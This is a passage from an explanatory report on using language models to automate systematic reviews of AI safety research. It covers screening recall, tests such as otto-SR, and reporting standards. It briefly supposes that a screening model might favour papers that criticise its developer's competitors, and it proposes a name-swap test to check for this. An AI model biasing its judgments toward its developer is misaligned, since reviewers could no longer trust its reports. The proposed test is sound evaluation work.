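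Expert judgment can be fast when the subject is narrow. The UN panel published its September report about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. A systematic review team would have had few studies to find at that point, because most of the evidence was a single incident and its investigators' accounts.

### Updating by suggestion

To update its database, the AI Risk Repository's team invites suggestions through a public form, reviews them regularly and applies its criteria to each document. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) lists 13 new documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. These updates came about four, four and eight months after the previous release.

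Of the nine documents in the latest batch, four dated from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2023. The oldest was *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the British government wrote for the Bletchley Park summit. It predated the team's original search in April 2024 but entered the Repository about two years after publication. Repeating the search might not have found it, because Scopus and preprint servers hold few government papers. Suggestions can add documents that a database search would miss, but nobody controls when they arrive.

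The Repository is now only partly systematic. The team still selects and codes documents by its published rules, so other people can check that work. But they cannot repeat the search for the 31 later documents, which came from whatever people happened to recommend. The Repository is now a systematic review of what the team could find in 2024, with later additions chosen by the same criteria.

Relying on suggestions submitted through a form matters little to someone who wants a list of possible risks, since every good suggestion makes the list more complete, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to follow trends. If documents about AI agents make up a larger share of the 2025 additions, authors may be writing more about agents, or people who study agents may be more likely to fill in the form. Researchers would have to repeat the search to distinguish between these explanations.

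The team could measure the problem by running the original search for 2025 alone. Suppose it found 20 eligible documents, eight of which were already in the Repository because someone had suggested them. Suggestions would then account for about 40 percent of the eligible documents in the databases. At that rate, the team would need to run the search for every release and use suggestions to find reports that are not in the databases. If the share were 90 percent, it could reasonably keep relying on suggestions and repeat the search every few years as a check.

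## Whether language models can do the reviewing

Kitchenham wrote that the main disadvantage of systematic reviews is the extra effort they take. Much of that effort goes into repetitive tasks like reading abstracts, copying out results and filling in forms. Language models can do these tasks quickly and cheaply, but their reliability depends on the step, and researchers have tested screening far more often than the other steps.

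### What 95 percent recall means

Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. A model with a recall of 95 percent finds 47 or 48 of them and misses two or three. If it also wrongly accepts 5 percent of the 950 irrelevant records, it passes on another 47 or 48. The team then has about 95 records to read instead of 1,000, and about half of the 95 are relevant. People take about 89 seconds to screen a record, according to *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026). At that speed, not having to screen the other 905 records saves one person about 22 hours.

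This model classifies 95 percent of the records correctly, but so does a program that rejects all 1,000, including every relevant one. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of screening. *PARIS* (2026), which presents a system for automating whole reviews, cites a test in which GPT-4 seemed as accurate as people on some tasks until the researchers corrected for chance and for the imbalance between relevant and irrelevant records.

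A quick check of the rejected records may not reveal these mistakes either. If the model rejected roughly 905 records and three of them were relevant, a person who rereads a random 100 has about a 70 percent chance of finding none of the three.

Losing three studies out of 50 at random would rarely change a conclusion. The loss is more serious if the missed studies have something in common, for example if the model rejects abstracts by engineers who do not use the term "AI safety". A recall figure does not show whether the missed studies share a feature like this.

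### Writing the search

Models can draft search strings, but the evidence for letting them run the search is weak. In *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact*, de Rijke, van den Hurk and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which models wrote medical queries that returned fewer irrelevant records but also missed more relevant ones, a trade-off they consider acceptable for a rapid review. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that models can write the search syntax but cannot yet retrieve records reliably enough on their own.

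Losses in searching and screening compound. If a search returns 60 percent of the relevant documents and a model keeps 95 percent of those, the review ends up with 57 percent. In AI safety the search is often the weaker step, since the AI Risk Repository's database search supplied only about half of its first 43 documents. A model may therefore be more useful for suggesting synonyms to search for. For instance, it might have suggested "intelligence explosion", which McLean and colleagues left out of their search string.

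### otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews

The boldest claims for automating reviews are about otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles, extract data and assess the risk of bias. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues first described it in a June 2025 preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, and tested it in four phases.

In the first phase, otto-SR screened 32,357 records from five medical reviews. A record counted as relevant if the original reviewers included it after reading the full text. otto-SR found 96.7 percent of the relevant records and correctly rejected 97.9 percent of the irrelevant ones. Graduate-level researchers on the same task found 81.7 percent and correctly rejected 98.1 percent. A team that rejects a model for missing about 3 percent of relevant studies may therefore miss more by relying on people.

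In the last phase, the team reran and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies. Across all 12, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 may have appeared after the original searches. In the new meta-analyses, two results became statistically significant and a third lost significance.

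Two human reviewers still checked every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used data they had verified. In a conference abstract of May 2026 with the same title, Cao did not mention this checking and described the performance as "superhuman". He also wrote that otto-SR had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this figure assumes one work-year per review. At the 1,110 hours per review that Borah and colleagues cite for specialists, 12 reviews would take about six and a half work-years, so doing them in two days would still save most of that time.

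The main reason for caution is that otto-SR's developers ran the tests. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, compiled by librarians, the developers had not released the tool as of 2026, so other teams cannot easily try it on their own reviews.

### Independent tests of screening

Other tests on medical reviews give good but less uniform results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models with human reviewers on five reviews, using prompts that the researchers had adjusted to favour recall. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90 percent of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77 and 89 percent. Each review had 20 to 70 eligible studies, so missing one could lower recall by up to five percentage points.

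Huotala and colleagues obtained much worse results in software engineering, which resembles AI safety more closely than medicine does. They used 34,528 records from 24 published reviews and treated the original reviewers' screening decisions as correct. Seven older models missed an average of 47 percent of the relevant papers, and two newer ones missed 51 percent. Running the most expensive models on every record would have cost an estimated $6,500, so the researchers tested all eight newer models on a sample of 1,726 records. The newer models missed 59 percent of the relevant papers in that sample, and the older ones missed 49 percent. In the example with 50 relevant records, missing 59 percent would leave the team with about 20.

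The newer models were stricter rather than simply worse. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 38 percent of the relevant papers in the sample, but 75 percent of the papers it accepted were relevant. The older GPT-4o found 64 percent, and about half of those it accepted were relevant. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the newer models averaged 0.365 per review and the older ones 0.347. This weakens the common objection that bad results come from testing outdated models, which *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* raises against most published evaluations.

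The choice of review mattered more than the choice of model. For the nine models that screened every record, the average share of relevant papers lost ranged from 18 percent in one review to 85 percent in another. Problems with the answer key may explain some of these losses. In two of the 24 reviews, the dataset contained only accepted papers, and some criteria concerned the year or place of publication, which an abstract rarely gives. But the models also lost 82 percent of the relevant papers in a review with 2,748 records and an ordinary mix of accepted and rejected papers. When the researchers rewrote the criteria of seven difficult reviews, recall improved only slightly.

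Adding a second model may help less than adding a second person. If two screeners each miss 5 percent of relevant records, and the team keeps any record that either accepts, it loses 0.25 percent if their misses are independent and 5 percent if they miss the same records. Huotala and colleagues found that models tended to agree, and warned that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes.

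A team can still get high recall by designing the screening for it. For *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) reviewed research on automating reviews and tested 22 open-weight models. Stating the inclusion and exclusion criteria in the prompt helped considerably. They then combined the votes of several models and set a low threshold for acceptance, which found every relevant record in their test set and cut the number of records people had to read by about 90 percent.

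Zabaleta and Lin also checked the models' decisions outside the test set. The models rejected 36,816 of the remaining records, and a person reread a random 500 of these and found two that were relevant. At that rate, the models would have missed about 147 relevant records while finding 1,767, a recall of about 92 percent. With only two misses in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 77 to 99 percent. The models had achieved perfect recall on the test set, which contained only a few dozen relevant records. This difference is a good reason to check the rejected records of every review.

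### Extraction, appraisal and synthesis

otto-SR's developers also tested it on 4,495 items of data from 495 medical studies. Here the correct answers came from people who compared the candidate answers without knowing their source. otto-SR was right 93.1 percent of the time and the human researchers 79.7 percent. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, had less consistent results. On one outside dataset their accuracy fell to 84.4 percent, then rose to 96.3 percent after they adjusted the method. They concluded that the system could assist a human reviewer but could not yet replace one for numerical data.

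Most of these items have a definite answer, such as the number of patients in a trial. Zabaleta and Lin also asked for information that authors can express in many ways. Their best models gave the correct publication year for 97 percent of papers, but recovered at most 30 percent of the evaluation results that people had recorded and 25 percent of the limitations. In a trial of the whole process, Llama 3.3 got every field right for only four of the 33 papers that reached extraction.

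The errors were mostly omissions. Some models were right about 92 percent of the evaluation results they reported, but they reported few of them. A reviewer who checks each extracted sentence against the paper will therefore find little wrong and may not notice what is missing. In AI safety, a model could omit that a safeguard worked only against single-message jailbreaks. Zabaleta and Lin graded these answers with a language model calibrated on human judgments. They did not test the leading commercial models on open-ended items, so current systems may do better.

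For quality appraisal, otto-SR's ratings of 345 studies agreed closely with the adjudicated ones for randomised trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and observational studies (0.95), but less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). These ratings follow established medical checklists. Reviewers of AI safety have no equivalent, and Dantas and colleagues had to write their own questions, so a model could follow a checklist perfectly without anyone knowing whether it was the right one.

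Synthesis is the hardest step to score. Ordinary software can calculate a pooled estimate once the data are correct, but there is no single correct account of why studies disagree. Models are also more likely to invent things during synthesis. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explains that a screening model only has to accept or reject a short text, while open-ended writing gives it more room to produce false content. The invented titles in the Shallow Review may be one example. Software can catch invented titles, but somebody has to read a cited work to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

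### A safety review screened by Claude

In August 2026, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed research on keeping language models safe in languages with little training data, including Hausa and Yoruba. They searched Semantic Scholar, arXiv and OpenAlex, then reduced the results in four steps:

| Step | Records removed | Records left |
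|---|---|---|
| Removal of duplicates | about 200 | about 1,300 |
| Filter by year and keywords | about 1,058 | 242 |
| Screening by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 172 | 70 |
| Manual revision | 20 | 50 |

Claude received the title, abstract and publication details of one paper at a time, along with the research questions and criteria. It returned a decision, a confidence level and a one-sentence justification. Lemofouet and colleagues published the prompt, so others can repeat this step.

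They write that "after verification, none of the papers excluded by Claude were useful". They mention two rounds of manual revision but do not explain who verified the exclusions, how many of the 172 excluded papers the checkers read, or whether the checkers had already seen Claude's decisions. The claim would be well supported if two people read all 172 abstracts without seeing the decisions. But if someone read a random 30, and 12 of the 172 were useful, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of finding none of the useful ones.

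Reading all 172 abstracts would take one person a little over four hours, so a full check was feasible. The larger risk is the keyword filter, which removed six times as many records as Claude did. The verification does not cover the records the filter removed, and Lemofouet and colleagues report no other check on them. The filter could have removed a paper on toxic speech in a single African language before it reached Claude, because its abstract used none of the expected terms.

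*Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, a review outside AI safety, also used a Claude model to screen papers, in two steps with a human check in the second. It reports 100 percent recall at each step, with about 84 percent of irrelevant papers correctly rejected. An appendix describes the validation, so readers can judge whether the test was large enough.

Neither review addresses a risk specific to AI safety, which is that a model might treat papers that criticise its own developer differently from those that criticise a competitor. Claude's developer, Anthropic, has an interest in what people conclude about the safety of language models. A team could test for this bias by swapping the company names in a set of abstracts and checking whether the model's decisions change.

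### What reviewers have to report

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the Joanna Briggs Institute and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence formed a joint group on AI methods in February 2025. Later that year the four organisations issued a position statement that allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result, and they should oversee the AI's work and report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment.

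PRISMA already calls for teams to report how many records an automation tool excluded and how many a person excluded, as *ReviewPilot* (2026) notes. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) proposes adding five levels of reporting based on the automated system's complexity. At any level, it calls for stronger validation when the output can change which studies enter the review and when people have not checked everything. Both conditions may apply to the low-resource language review.

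Climate researchers at a workshop that de Rijke and colleagues report on set a stricter standard, calling for "zero tolerance for black boxes" in evidence for the IPCC because governments might otherwise distrust its conclusions. That standard would be hard to meet with a commercial language model. The developer can also change the model between updates of a living review, so Zabaleta and Lin mainly tested models that researchers can store and rerun.

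### Cheap surveys and arXiv's response

The same models can write a narrative review in minutes. On 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. arXiv describes this as a change in moderation practice, and HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion.

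arXiv's reason was the number of submissions. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, language models had made them easy to produce, and most were little more than annotated bibliographies. These surveys waste readers' time, and they can also distort later reviews. If ten generated surveys repeat a risk from one original paper, a team that counts how many documents mention each risk may count the same idea 11 times.

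The rule also delays good reviews. The AI Risk Repository's journal article came out 19 months after its preprint. Under the new rule, a similar team might have to wait that long or publish elsewhere. Peer review also doesn't reliably catch invented references unless the reviewers look them up.

### Where automation saves the most

The time a language model could save by screening records depends on how much of a review's work is screening. Even with active learning, the Repository's team screened 7,945 records, about 196 hours of work for one person at 89 seconds each, and read 91 documents in full. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had about 2,800 records to screen, or 69 hours at the same rate, but read 383 papers in full. If each full reading took an hour, a perfect screening model would have saved the Repository's team about two-thirds of its combined screening and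 reading time, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh only about 15 percent.

Living reviews could gain even more, because the team has to repeat the screening at every update. The review of nerve pain in animals turned up about 300 new records a month, or more than seven hours of screening. A model that wrongly accepts 5 percent of irrelevant records would leave the team about 15 of them to read each month, plus the relevant ones. Huotala and colleagues paid only about $12 per review to run DeepSeek V4 Pro on an average of about 1,440 records.

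On this evidence, automation helps systematic reviewers more than narrative ones. It reduces the time their method takes, which was its main limitation, and they can use their written criteria and labelled records to measure a model's mistakes. An expert who asks a model to draft a survey also saves time, but has no comparable way to measure what the draft left out. Systematic reviewers lose this advantage if they don't measure the model's mistakes.

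Neither group can rely on a model to judge a conceptual argument. A model could collect 50 papers on whether AI systems would resist being switched off, sort them by premise and draft objections to each. But it could score perfectly on screening and extraction and still accept a false premise that all 50 papers share, because screening scores measure agreement with human decisions about relevance, and extraction scores measure agreement with what people found in a paper.
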